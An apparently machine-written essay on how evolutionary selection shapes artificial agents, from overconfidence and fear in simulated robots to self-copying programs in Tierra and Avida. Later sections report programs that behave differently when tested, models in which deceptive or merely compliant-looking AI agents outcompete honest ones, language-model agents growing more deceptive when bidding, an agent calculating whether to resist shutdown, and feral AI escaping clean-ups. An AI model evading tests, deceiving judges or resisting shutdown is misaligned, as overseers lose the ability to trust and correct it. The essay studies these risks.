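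Nothing in the model is specific to animals, so overconfidence could evolve in artificial agents too. But *Overconfidence is universal?* points out that underconfidence could also evolve. The study tested people from four populations and found that their overconfidence varied with the topic, their knowledge and the incentives.

Calling the result a false belief is also questionable. A robot that knew its strength was 5 but claimed every battery whose other claimant looked weaker than 7 would behave exactly like one that believed its strength was 7, and would leave as many copies. McKay and Efferson raise this difficulty for theories that treat biased beliefs as useful adaptations. They argue that such theories must also assume that something limits an agent's ability to form accurate beliefs. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) likewise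 consider explanations based on overestimating success in conflicts to be incomplete.

The distinction matters to a designer because an agent may use one belief for many decisions. A robot that believes its strength is 7 might also try to lift a load that crushes it, while a bold rule about batteries affects only its decisions about batteries. A designer could therefore give agents an accurate measurement of their strength and let selection adjust the rule.

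### Superstition and caution

The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko made a similar case for superstition in 2009. They defined it as acting on a connection between two events when one does not cause the other. If a rustle in the grass means a predator with probability *p*, and running away brings a benefit *b* when there is a predator and costs *c* every time, running away pays when:

*pb* > *c*

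If one in 50 rustles in the grass comes from a predator, and escaping a predator adds 200 units of fitness, then running from every rustle brings an average benefit of 4 units. If running uses up only 1 unit, selection will favour an animal that runs every time, although it is wrong 49 times out of 50. If rustling leaves, which never hide a predator, are just as common and the animal can't tell the two sounds apart, the average benefit falls to 2 units, so it should still run from both. An artificial agent with poor sensors and one severe danger would face the same trade-off. Better sensors would prevent false alarms about leaves, but not those about grass.

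Risk aversion depends even more on how the designer sets up selection. Suppose five docking robots charge for exactly 20 seconds in every trial, while a sixth charges for 40 seconds half the time and not at all otherwise. All six average 20 seconds. If the program allocates six places in the next generation in proportion to charging time, the sixth robot gets 6 × 40/140 = 1.71 copies when it charges and none when it doesn't, an average of 0.86. Its 40-second score raises the total, so each second of charging yields fewer copies. The effect is tiny in a population of 600 with only one such robot, which would average 0.998 copies.

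*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013) found that simulated agents evolved to prefer safer gambles when they lived in small populations or small groups. Each agent inherited a number between 0 and 1, which was its chance of winning the only gamble of its life. Winners received 1 divided by that chance and losers received nothing, so every gamble was worth 1 on average. Without any preference for safety, the average inherited chance would have stayed near 0.5, but in populations of 100 it rose to 0.69. Populations of 5,000 or more showed little or no preference unless the researchers divided them into small groups. Groups of 128 evolved risk aversion even when half of their members moved to other groups every generation.

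The preference faded when agents also received a large guaranteed payoff or gambled many times in their lives. It should therefore be weaker when designers average each agent's score over several trials, as Duarte and colleagues did with their boats.

A different copying rule can reverse the result. If the program instead copies the best two of the six docking robots three times each, the gambler is among them half the time and averages 1.5 copies, while each steady robot averages 0.9. In *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, Kolodny and Stern (2017) also found that the attitude to risk that selection favours can depend on reproduction rules, population size and the number of decisions in a lifetime.

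Some risks affect many individuals at once. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the extra driving probably caused a substantial number of deaths. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, suggest that dread of shared risks is an adaptation to dangers like storms, which can kill a large share of a gene's carriers at once. Copies of a program also share risks, since one bug can disable all of them. Selection might therefore give artificial agents a similar dread without anyone copying it from people.

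### Fear and aggression

Emotions can be useful to artificial agents. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes several experiments in which agents with emotion-like mechanisms reached their goals in fewer steps than agents without them. A designer may therefore add something like fear on purpose, but it can also evolve.

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated prey and predators that learned, reproduced and died in a walled field. Each agent inherited four numbers that determined how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. It had to learn everything else. Kanagawa and Doya say prey have evolved fear when they find the sight of predators unrewarding, but the term does not imply any feeling.

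Most prey evolved fear of predators in three of the five main runs. In the other two, most were attracted to predators but also strongly attracted to other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had replaced individual escape as a defence. When they made the predators better hunters by giving them wider mouths, the prey evolved stronger fear.

The researchers then replaced the predators with pits that took 10 units of energy from any agent that fell in. This harm was not enough to make fear of the pits evolve in any of the five runs they analysed. The agents became attracted to the pits instead, because food collected around them and a well-fed agent could survive several falls.

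With less food, the prey became more solitary but not much more fearful, partly because the number of predators also fell. With more food, most prey had no fear of predators. This result is less certain, since Kanagawa and Doya could use only five of their 13 runs with more food, mainly because of extinctions.

An animal needs some inborn fear because it can't learn from its own death. A designer can let an artificial agent learn from its own destruction by restoring it from a backup that includes its memory of the accident. *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (2009) notes that digital organisms are much easier to preserve than biological ones, because they are easy to copy and usually live in closed environments. Expensive robots that work outdoors are harder to replace, so their designers might want them to fear hazards such as staircases.

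Backups could make aggression worse, however, because an agent with a replaceable body has less reason to avoid a fight. In the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, hawks fight for a prize until they win or get hurt, and doves retreat if attacked. If the prize adds *b* to an animal's fitness and an injury subtracts *c*, hawks take over when *b* is larger than *c*. Otherwise, the stable proportion of hawks is *b*/*c*. If the prize adds 2 and an injury subtracts 10, a fifth of the population are hawks. If easier repairs reduce the loss from injury to 4, half are.

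The designer can reduce aggression more reliably by removing the rivalry, for instance by selecting whole groups, as Muir did with his hens and Floreano and colleagues did with some of their robots. Providing more resources may help if it makes each one less worth fighting over, but the programs in Jha and colleagues' simulation cooperated more on arithmetic when energy was scarce. Outside the laboratory, the designer may also be unable to remove rivals that other companies have built or to end shortages of chips and money.

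### Would selection produce suffering?

Biased judgement and fear can be defined by what an agent does, but suffering also has to feel bad. Nobody knows whether any artificial agent could have such an experience. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) responds to this uncertainty by proposing a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it.

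Metzinger regards the evolution of complex nervous systems as a first explosion of suffering, and wants to prevent a second in machines. Conscious machines could eventually outnumber people. We can't calculate the risk, because we have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to hardware other than brains. He considers it unethical to take such a risk when the harm could be this large and irreversible.

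According to Metzinger, a mind can suffer only if it meets at least four conditions:

- it is conscious;
- it has a conscious model of itself;
- it can be in states that it wants to end;
- it experiences those states as simply real and its own, and cannot step back and see them as representations.

The docking robot B1 presumably meets none of the four conditions. Kanagawa and Doya's prey learn to avoid what their inherited rewards make unrewarding, which resembles the third condition but does not show that they meet the other three.

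Metzinger has two reasons to think that selection could produce suffering again. Suffering forces an organism to learn to avoid whatever causes it, and companies might find it attractive if it made AI systems learn faster. He also thinks the ability to see experiences as representations rarely evolved in animals because it requires extra computation. If he is right, an evolutionary search that rewarded efficiency would tend to leave out that ability too. But he considers the human fear of death an avoidable product of our history and thinks rational machines could exist without it.

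The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm done to minds inside a computer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he warns that mind crime would be especially hard to avoid if people used evolution to produce humanlike intelligence. The number of minds involved could be enormous. Waibel and colleagues' test of Hamilton's rule alone simulated about 400 million robots. Controllers that simple are very unlikely to suffer, but a similar search among much more complex minds could create and discard as many before anyone knew whether they could suffer.

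*The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which uncontrolled evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Selection would not preserve enjoyment if agents without it left more copies.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's proposal is unsound as formulated and rests on a category error. If software is the wrong kind of thing to have experiences, a ban would prevent no suffering. However, Metzinger claims only that we do not know whether machines will become conscious, so a critic would have to show that the possibility is remote enough to ignore.

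Another objection is that Metzinger assumes preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. Someone who gave them equal weight might accept some risk of creating miserable minds for a good chance of creating many happy ones. Metzinger also admits that the research needed to understand suffering could lead to the first machines that suffer, or help malicious people cause suffering deliberately.

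*The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests a less drastic option than a ban, which is to adapt the rules for animal experiments, under which researchers should replace animals where possible, use fewer of them and reduce their distress. Someone running an evolutionary search could, for example, use simpler agents or test fewer candidates without first settling whether the agents are conscious.

### Flawed minds and the designer's goal

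A mind with biological flaws may still accept its designer's goal. A robot that overrates its strength and runs from rustling leaves can want exactly what its designer wants, and let a technician switch it off. Nor are such flaws necessary for a mind to reject the goal, since Omohundro's chess robot needs no fear or faulty reasoning to resist being switched off.

Metzinger describes how a machine might come to see itself as a moral agent with absolute worth and impose duties on itself that conflict with what people want. It might decide that it owed nothing to people who failed to respect it, and defend its own existence on ethical grounds rather than from fear of death. Better reasoning would not necessarily lead such a machine to return to its designer's goal.

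Flaws can still affect whether an agent acts on a goal that differs from its designers'. Suppose an agent gains 1 point if it resists a shutdown unnoticed, loses 4 if people catch it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the chance of being caught is 30 percent, the expected value of resisting is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so an agent with accurate beliefs will comply. An overconfident agent that puts the chance at 10 percent will expect to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and will resist. Correcting its overconfidence would make it comply in this case, but it would still resist if the actual chance of being caught fell below 20 percent.

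## Do agents that reproduce freely still do a designer's task?

In most of the experiments described so far, people decided which agents to copy. Under ecosystem selection nobody decides, and an agent leaves copies if it survives and reaches a place where it can copy itself. A designer might still want useful work from such agents, such as robots that mine the seabed or explore another planet and may have to adapt for years without supervision. A few researchers have built small worlds where agents reproduce this way, some with no task and some in which doing a task gives an agent an advantage.

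### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray described Tierra, the best-known artificial world in which programs have no assigned task, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Its descendants competed for memory and for processor time, which the system gave to each program in turn in small slices. When the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that made errors. The system also introduced random mutations, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

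Parasites usually appeared early in a run, and a change to a single bit was enough to produce one. Programs in Tierra find places in their own code by searching for short patterns. In the original program, one pattern marked the start of the copying routine and another marked the end of the program. A mutation could turn the first pattern into the second. The mutated program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and left the copying routine out of its offspring.

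Such an offspring could not reproduce alone, but it could use a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. It also had less to copy. If copying time is proportional to length, a parasite of 45 instructions can make about 1.8 copies (80/45) in the time its 80-instruction host needs for one.

Some programs of 79 instructions soon appeared that resisted the parasites. A parasite that Ray put between two of them soon died out, although the same parasite could live alongside the original program indefinitely. A new parasite of 51 instructions then overcame the resistance. Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite borrowed their copying routine, they kept control of its processor and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. The memory filled with close relatives of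 the hyper-parasites, some of which could reproduce only in groups. Cheaters later invaded these groups.

Ray designed none of this, and he gave the programs no task. But the parasites show what would probably have happened if he had. Suppose the original program had contained 20 extra instructions, making 100 in total, that calculated something useful to Ray. A mutant that lost the extra instructions would have copied itself about 1.25 times as fast. Selection would have removed the calculation unless it helped a program to reproduce.

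### Random programs that evolved to copy and calculate

A designer can try to prevent this by rewarding agents for doing the task. In July 2026, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues at Google tested this idea in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, using a world like the one in which Jha and colleagues studied stealing. They started with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, so the ability to copy themselves also had to evolve. They divided the programs among 32 grids and assigned each grid a formula, such as 2*n*, *n*² + *n* or *n*³.

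Before a program could interact with a partner, the system tested it on three numbers between 0 and 15. A program that got any of them wrong had a 30 percent chance of going on to interact. For a program that got all three right, the chance was:

1 − 0.3 × *k*/512

Here *k* is the average number of steps the program took, up to a limit of 512. In an interaction, the two programs ran side by side in memory, as in Jha and colleagues' world, and the system did not copy either of them.

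A program that answers correctly in 55 steps has a 97 percent chance of interacting with a partner, more than three times the chance of one that fails. But the extra interactions help it spread only if it can also overwrite its partner's code with its own.

The earliest successful copiers used all 32 of their bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could calculate, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later, programs evolved that used the processor's block-copy instruction, which can do the same job in four bytes and so left 28 free for arithmetic. The number of solved tasks then began to grow, and programs that could both copy themselves and solve tasks spread faster than those that could only copy.

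When Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, the compact copiers still took over, because mutations damaged them less often, but they took longer to do so. The researchers then disabled the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, except for one that copies a single byte at a time. Programs evolved a loop around that instruction, and the loop reliably replaced the first copiers within ten million rounds only when there were tasks.

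Harder formulas required contact between grids. In the main experiment, 5 percent of partners came from anywhere in the population, so a program that could calculate 2*n* might reach a grid that rewarded *n*² + *n* and need only a few changes. Without this exchange, no grid got beyond linear formulas. When Cicala and colleagues gave a single formula to the whole population, 32 times as many programs as in one grid, it solved only some of the simplest formulas. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. Populations that drew half their partners from anywhere did worse on the harder formulas than those that drew 5 percent.

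To find out how much free copying reduced success at the task, the researchers repeated the experiment with the system, rather than the programs, doing the copying. The table shows how many of 2,000 runs of each kind solved a given formula within a million rounds.

| Type of formula | Programs copied themselves | System copied programs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as 2*n* | Large majority | Large majority |
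| Quadratic, such as *n*² + *n* | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| Cubic, such as *n*³ | 4–7% | 21–31% |

A designer who wanted cubic formulas would therefore get much better results by controlling the copying. When the system did the copying, a program could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and its offspring contained no copying errors. These two advantages could explain the whole difference, so the programs' reproduction need not have conflicted with the task. Programs with more than 32 bytes might lose less by copying themselves.

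Cicala and colleagues also defined "solved" generously. They counted a formula as solved when at least 10 percent of the programs in its grid gave the right answer for all 16 possible numbers, so most of the programs in a successful grid could still be failing the task.

Some programs evolved to copy themselves when interacting with a partner but not during the test, where copying could not produce offspring and only wasted steps. Their behaviour depended on one of the processor's registers, which always started at zero in an interaction. In the test, the same register held the number that the program had to use, which was rarely zero. Skipping a copy that takes 46 steps raises the chance of interacting by less than three percentage points, but in some runs this was enough for selection to favour it. The programs still gave correct answers, but someone who watched them only during the test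 would have concluded that they did not copy themselves.

### Robots that spread their controllers on contact

Robots cannot yet build their own offspring easily, but their controllers can spread from one robot to another, which researchers call embodied evolution. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) describes how each robot sends its controller to robots it meets and stores the ones it receives. When its own controller's time runs out, the robot picks one from its store, usually mutates it and runs the result, without a central computer comparing the robots.

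Robots that exchange controllers are a case halfway between breeding and an ecosystem. People write the rules for the exchange and may add a score, but a robot's behaviour also affects how many others it meets. A controller that does its task very well will not spread if its robot meets no others.

Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, compared evolution with and without a task. They simulated 100 small wheeled robots in a large arena with obstacles and 300 pucks, half green and half red. Each controller drove its robot for about 2,000 time steps. The robot then stood still for 200 steps as an "egg" and collected controllers from robots that passed nearby.

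In the version without a task, each egg picked one of these controllers at random. Robots that stood still reached few eggs, so the population evolved to travel long distances. The robots ran over some pucks, but only by accident.

To add a task, the researchers had each controller carry a count of the pucks it had collected, and selection at the eggs favoured controllers with high counts. Over 64 runs, the robots evolved to collect far more pucks and still reached about as many eggs as before. The two aims were easy to combine because travelling widely helps a robot find both eggs and pucks.

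Haasdijk and colleagues also treated the two colours as separate tasks and found that a population can neglect one of them. When robots moved faster if they stuck to one colour, most populations collected almost entirely red pucks or almost entirely green ones. The researchers largely prevented this by having each egg give more credit for the colour that was scarcer in the counts it had received. If those counts added up to 90 green pucks and 10 red ones, a red puck would be worth about nine green ones. This failed when specialising gave a very large advantage.

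### When the task shortens a robot's life

Designers face a harder case when the task makes an agent less likely to survive. In *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk (2015) made the pucks poisonous. Each puck a robot picked up reduced the robot's remaining lifetime by a fixed percentage, from 0 to 50 depending on the experiment.

Even moderate poison shortens a robot's life considerably. If a robot with 2,000 steps to live picks up a puck every 100 steps and each one removes 10 percent of its remaining time, it lives about 1,110 steps. At 50 percent, it lives only about 430. A robot that dies early has less time to pass its controller to eggs.

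The robots evolved to avoid poisonous pucks when eggs picked controllers at random, but went on collecting them when eggs favoured controllers with high counts. Per active step, these robots picked up about as many pucks at 20 percent poison as when the pucks were harmless, and their rate dropped noticeably only at 50 percent. Even then, they collected many more pucks than robots without the task collected when the pucks were harmless.

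Haasdijk had not expected puck collecting to spread so easily, but the way eggs chose controllers helps to explain it. An egg compared two of the controllers it had received and kept the one whose robot had collected more pucks. Suppose half the robots collect pucks and the other half avoid them, and the avoiders live long enough to reach twice as many eggs. Two thirds of the controllers in the eggs then come from avoiders. But an egg keeps an avoider's controller only when both controllers it compares come from avoiders, which happens 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the time. It keeps a collector's controller the other 5/9 of the time, so collectors become more common despite their shorter lives.

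Selection can therefore preserve a task that harms the agents doing it, provided that success at the task still affects which agents reproduce. Haasdijk's robots could not change that rule. They also could not alter their own counts, because their genomes controlled only the wheels. In embodied evolution, as Bredeche and colleagues point out, robots have to measure their own performance and report it to each other. A controller that could inflate its count would spread without collecting anything.

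A designer might instead try to make the task useful for survival. In *Increasing Reward in Biased Natural Selection Decreases Task Performance*, Haasdijk (2016) gave robots extra lifetime for each puck they collected and had eggs pick controllers at random. The robots learned to do this, but a larger reward made them worse at it in every setting he tried.

Part of the reason is that there are fewer eggs when robots live longer. If each robot spends 2,000 steps active and 200 as an egg, about nine robots in 100 are eggs at any moment. If robots are active for 4,000 steps, the number falls to about five, so each robot has fewer chances to spread its controller. Haasdijk found that larger rewards also weakened selection when robots met eggs. A designer who rewards agents with longer lives may therefore change how they reproduce as well as what they do.

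Tasks in this field have been simple, mostly avoiding obstacles, moving to a light or collecting objects. Still, Bredeche and colleagues warn that robots which adapt by themselves may develop in ways their users do not want. Close supervision would reduce this risk, but it may be impossible in the remote places where such robots would be most useful.

### Would attempts to eliminate feral AI breed harder strains?

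If self-copying AI agents escaped, people would try to delete them. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that imperfect attempts at control would favour the agents that evade them, just as the widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistant bacteria.

Repeated clean-ups could quickly favor agents that hide. Suppose a million copies of an agent are loose, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. Each clean-up deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 50 percent of the hidden ones, and the survivors of both kinds then multiply equally fast. The ratio of hidden to ordinary copies grows fiftyfold with each clean-up. It starts at about 1 to 10,000, and after three clean-ups it is 12.5 to 1. The first clean-up deletes 99 percent of all copies, but the fourth deletes only about 54 percent.

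A clean-up method could work while there are few copies and fail once there are more. If 1,000 copies were loose and one in 10,000 could hide on average, there would be roughly a 10 percent chance that any of them could hide. Researchers have reported that language-model agents copied themselves in tests, but resistance would also require a population of copies with inherited differences.

The experiments with free reproduction partly support the antibiotic argument. In Tierra, new parasites evolved that could get past their hosts' resistance. In Cicala and colleagues' world, programs evolved a way to copy themselves without the block-copy instruction, though the new method took much longer to spread. But defences can also succeed completely, since Tierra's hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

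Ray was already concerned about this danger in 1991. He ran Tierra on a simulated computer, where the programs were only data, partly because programs that evolved on real computers might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. He also suspected that evolution in real machine code might not get far, because almost any random change breaks the program. That is less reassuring about an AI agent that can write code, since it could choose its changes and test them before making copies.

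Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate. People have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, as with computer viruses and parasites. Defenders learn to recognise a new virus long before it has infected every computer, and predators rarely kill all their prey. He thinks the outcome could be different if a rogue AI improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, but he finds this very implausible.

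The history of computer viruses is mainly a contest between people who write viruses and people who write defences. Boudry points out that some viruses change their own code, but a programmer has to build in this ability. Decades of successful defence are therefore better evidence about human attackers than about programs that could invent new attacks by themselves.

Parasites are a better example of evolution, but a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly has nowhere to live, and that constraint might not apply to AI. Feral agents would need computers and electricity, but they would depend on people only as long as people were needed to supply these.

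Boudry acknowledges that human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction, which is an exception to his rule. But he argues that those animals faced a much more intelligent rival, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones.

His objection to comparing an AI escape with the start of the COVID pandemic is stronger. Natural selection had spent a very long time shaping the virus's lineage to spread, while people have bred AI systems from the start. A newly escaped agent might therefore be poor at surviving in the wild. A commenter on Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the friendly traits that people bred into their ancestors.

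Such traits could give people time to respond, but how much time depends on how fast the agents reproduce. Dogs take a year or more to produce a new generation, while a program may take minutes. An agent that people had bred to find security holes would also start with some of the skills it needed.

Nobody has observed anything close to this kind of evolution in a computer. Stepney concludes that no virtual system has met all her requirements for life, which include adapting to its surroundings without limit. The programs in Tierra and in Cicala and colleagues' work were tiny and ran in environments that a researcher could switch off. Both cases show that evolution can get round a partial defence, but they don't show how well people could defend themselves against much more capable agents spread across computers that nobody could switch off all at once.

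## Does selection by human judges favour the appearance of compliance?

Some of the programs in Cicala and colleagues' experiment copied themselves when they met a partner but not while the system was testing them. This was harmless because the test covered only arithmetic. The same behaviour would be more worrying in agents that people test for obedience. If agents that look compliant leave more copies, selection will favour looking compliant, which may be easier to do without actually complying.

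### Playing dead in Avida

Charles Ofria ran into this problem in Avida, an artificial world of small self-copying programs. Lehman and colleagues report that he was studying how these programs cope with frequent mutations. Programs that performed certain tasks with the numbers they received could run their code faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to keep this advantage from growing so that he could study resistance to mutation separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

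Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that his test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to recognise those numbers and stop copying themselves, so they passed the test and then copied themselves faster than their parents in the main environment.

He next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. Suppose a mutant performs a task in half of its trials, and leaves twice as many copies as its parent's type when it does. It has a 50 percent chance of passing the test. If it passes, its descendants will leave 1.5 times as many copies per generation on average, and after ten generations they will outnumber the descendants of an ordinary organism by about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰). Allowing for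 the risk of deletion, the mutant can expect about 29 times as many descendants as an ordinary organism.

Ofria's third attempt worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

These organisms knew nothing about Ofria, just as robots bred to swerve from shadows would know nothing about technicians. His first two tests removed only the fast organisms that they detected, and so selected for evasion.

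### AIs that design their successors

Ofria's organisms depended on random mutations. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AIs that write their own successors, which may have little in common with their parents. He represents all the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree. Program *n* designs program *m* with probability *Q*<sub>mn</sub>, which depends on how program *n* works and is outside human control. People control the fitness function *f*, which is the amount of computing power they give each program's descendants. If *x*<sub>n</sub> is program *n*'s share of the population and *f̄* is the average fitness, then:

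share of *m* in the next generation = Σ *Q*<sub>mn</sub> *f*<sub>n</sub> *x*<sub>n</sub> / *f̄*

The sum covers every program *n* that might design *m*.

Control over *f* does not guarantee progress. If each program designed a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness would fall in every generation, because people would have nothing better to choose. Harris therefore adds a condition he calls locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that will only ever produce more copies, so the population cannot lose a good design. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness will approach the highest value the programs can reach.

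Harris then supposes that people's judgment of a program has two parts, one for what it can really do and one for how well it deceives them:

*f* = *f*<sub>C</sub> + *f*<sub>D</sub>

He assumes that a program can combine any level of capability with any level of deception, and that the two change independently from parent to successor. The highest total then requires the highest value of both, so selection pushes both towards their maximum.

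Suppose, for example, that less capable agents earn 2 points for their work and more capable agents earn 4, and that deceptive agents persuade the judges to award them 1 point more. Each agent's descendants receive computing power in proportion to its points, and agents design only exact copies of themselves. Of the 1,000 agents at the start, 997 are honest and less capable, one is honest and more capable, one is deceptive and less capable, and one is deceptive and more capable.

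| Agent | Points | Share at start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, honest | 2 | 99.7% | 87.9% | 8.6% | under 0.1% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Capable, honest | 4 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| Capable, deceptive | 5 | 0.1% | 8.6% | 82.1% | 98.9% |

The judges would see the average score rise from 2 to almost 5. Most of that improvement would be real, since the agents' work would have doubled in value, but nearly all of the agents would be deceptive.

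The result assumes that learning to deceive doesn't reduce an agent's ability. If it lowered a capable agent's ability by 1.5 points, the agent would score 3.5 and lose to its honest rival. Detection could have the same effect. If the judges caught more than a fifth of the deceivers and gave them nothing, the capable deceivers would average fewer than 4 points. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of their code, and AIs that adapt their designs to human behaviour. An AI that could study its judges might learn to deceive them much faster than deception would evolve through selection alone.

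Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgment. Selection would then no longer favour skill at deceiving people. Harris accepts that agents could still exploit flaws in the scoring, as GenProg did when it returned an empty list. In Avida, Ofria's test compared two copying rates without any human judgment, yet organisms still evolved to behave differently when tested. Many things that people want from AI, such as honest advice, also have no reliable automatic score. Harris points out that even an accurate score would not rule out rare catastrophic failures.

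### When harsher penalties backfire

Judges could also penalise agents that disobey. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT ask which agents would spread if people limited the copying of those they judged to be serving themselves. Their model has four types of agent:

- *self-directed* agents put everything into their own copying and accept the penalty when people catch them;
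- *compliant* agents do something useful for people, at a cost *c* to their growth;
- *display* agents are also self-directed, but pay a cost *c*<sub>D</sub> to look compliant;
- *escape* agents pay a cost *c*<sub>E</sub> to copy themselves through channels that people do not control.

An agent that the judges classify as self-directed loses a fraction *π* of its copies. The judges misclassify self-directed and compliant agents with probability *ε*. Compared with a self-directed agent that faces no penalty, the four types grow at these rates:

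self-directed = 1 − (1 − *ε*)*π*

compliant = (1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*)

display = 1 − *c*<sub>D</sub>

escape = 1 − *c*<sub>E</sub>

Compliance beats open self-direction only if the penalty is large enough:

*π* > *c* / (1 − 2*ε* + *cε*)

It beats display and escape only if the penalty is small enough:

*π* < (*c*<sub>min</sub> − *c*) / (*ε*(1 − *c*))

Here *c*<sub>min</sub> is the lower of the costs of display and escape. The upper limit exists because judges sometimes penalise compliant agents by mistake. Harsher penalties increase the harm these mistakes do to compliant agents but do not change the cost of display.

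In an example from Lo and Zhao, compliance reduces an agent's growth by 10 percent, display by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent, and judges are wrong 10 percent of the time. Display agents grow at 0.85 whether the penalty is 0.3 or 0.9. Compliant agents grow at 0.873 under the smaller penalty, so compliance spreads, but at 0.819 under the larger one, so display spreads.

The range of useful penalties shrinks quickly as judges make more mistakes. The table keeps the same costs and changes only the error rate.

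| Judges' error rate | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | no limit |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In the last row no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to deter open self-direction also makes pretending more advantageous than complying. The same is true at any error rate if pretending takes less effort than complying. It often does for a language model, since claiming to have run a test takes less work than running it.

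The model assumes, however, that judges never detect a display agent. If they caught one in ten, a penalty of 0.9 would reduce display's growth to about 0.77, and compliance would win again. As long as pretending itself slows growth more than complying does, a harsher penalty cannot make display win unless judges wrongly accuse compliant agents more often than they catch pretenders. Better detection is therefore an alternative to milder penalties.

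Lo and Zhao also consider what happens when human control ends. Display agents would turn out to have been self-directed all along. Genuinely compliant agents would begin to decline relative to self-directed ones unless people continued to reward them. If compliance reduced growth by 5 percent per generation, the ratio of compliant to self-directed agents would fall to about 8 percent of its original value after 50 generations (0.95⁵⁰).

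### Bidding for a client's approval

Unlike Ofria's organisms, language-model agents can mislead a judge in words. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and delivery times. A client chose a winner based on the agents' public statements, and an auditor that could see the profiles counted the false claims. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

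After a session, each agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results when the prompts did not mention whether deception was allowed.

| Model | Bids won before | Bids won after | Deceptive turns before | Deceptive turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
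| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

All six models became more successful and more deceptive, but deception may not explain their success, because the agents may also have learned to write better bids. When Ying and colleagues told agents to aim for honesty while revising their instructions, Gemini won every contract, and only about 40 percent of its turns were deceptive. But under this guidance Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four under neutral guidance, although fewer of their turns contained any.

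Before any revision, the agents in Ying and colleagues' experiment made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions. The researchers describe deception as emerging spontaneously, but the experiment is better evidence that competition strengthens an existing habit.

They also tested whether strategies developed in one scenario worked in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after revising their instructions with the aim of deceiving, whereas Qwen won only about six after aiming for honesty. This small difference is weak evidence for their conclusion that deception transfers better than honesty. After deception-guided revision, the two models also failed to recognise about 30 percent of their own deception, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on agents to report their own conduct.

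### Good habits that wear off

Agents can also lose habits that developers trained into them, without deceiving anyone. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small Qwen model to use a programming tool for mathematics. They then gave each version easy problems and kept a record of its choices and rewards in its prompt.

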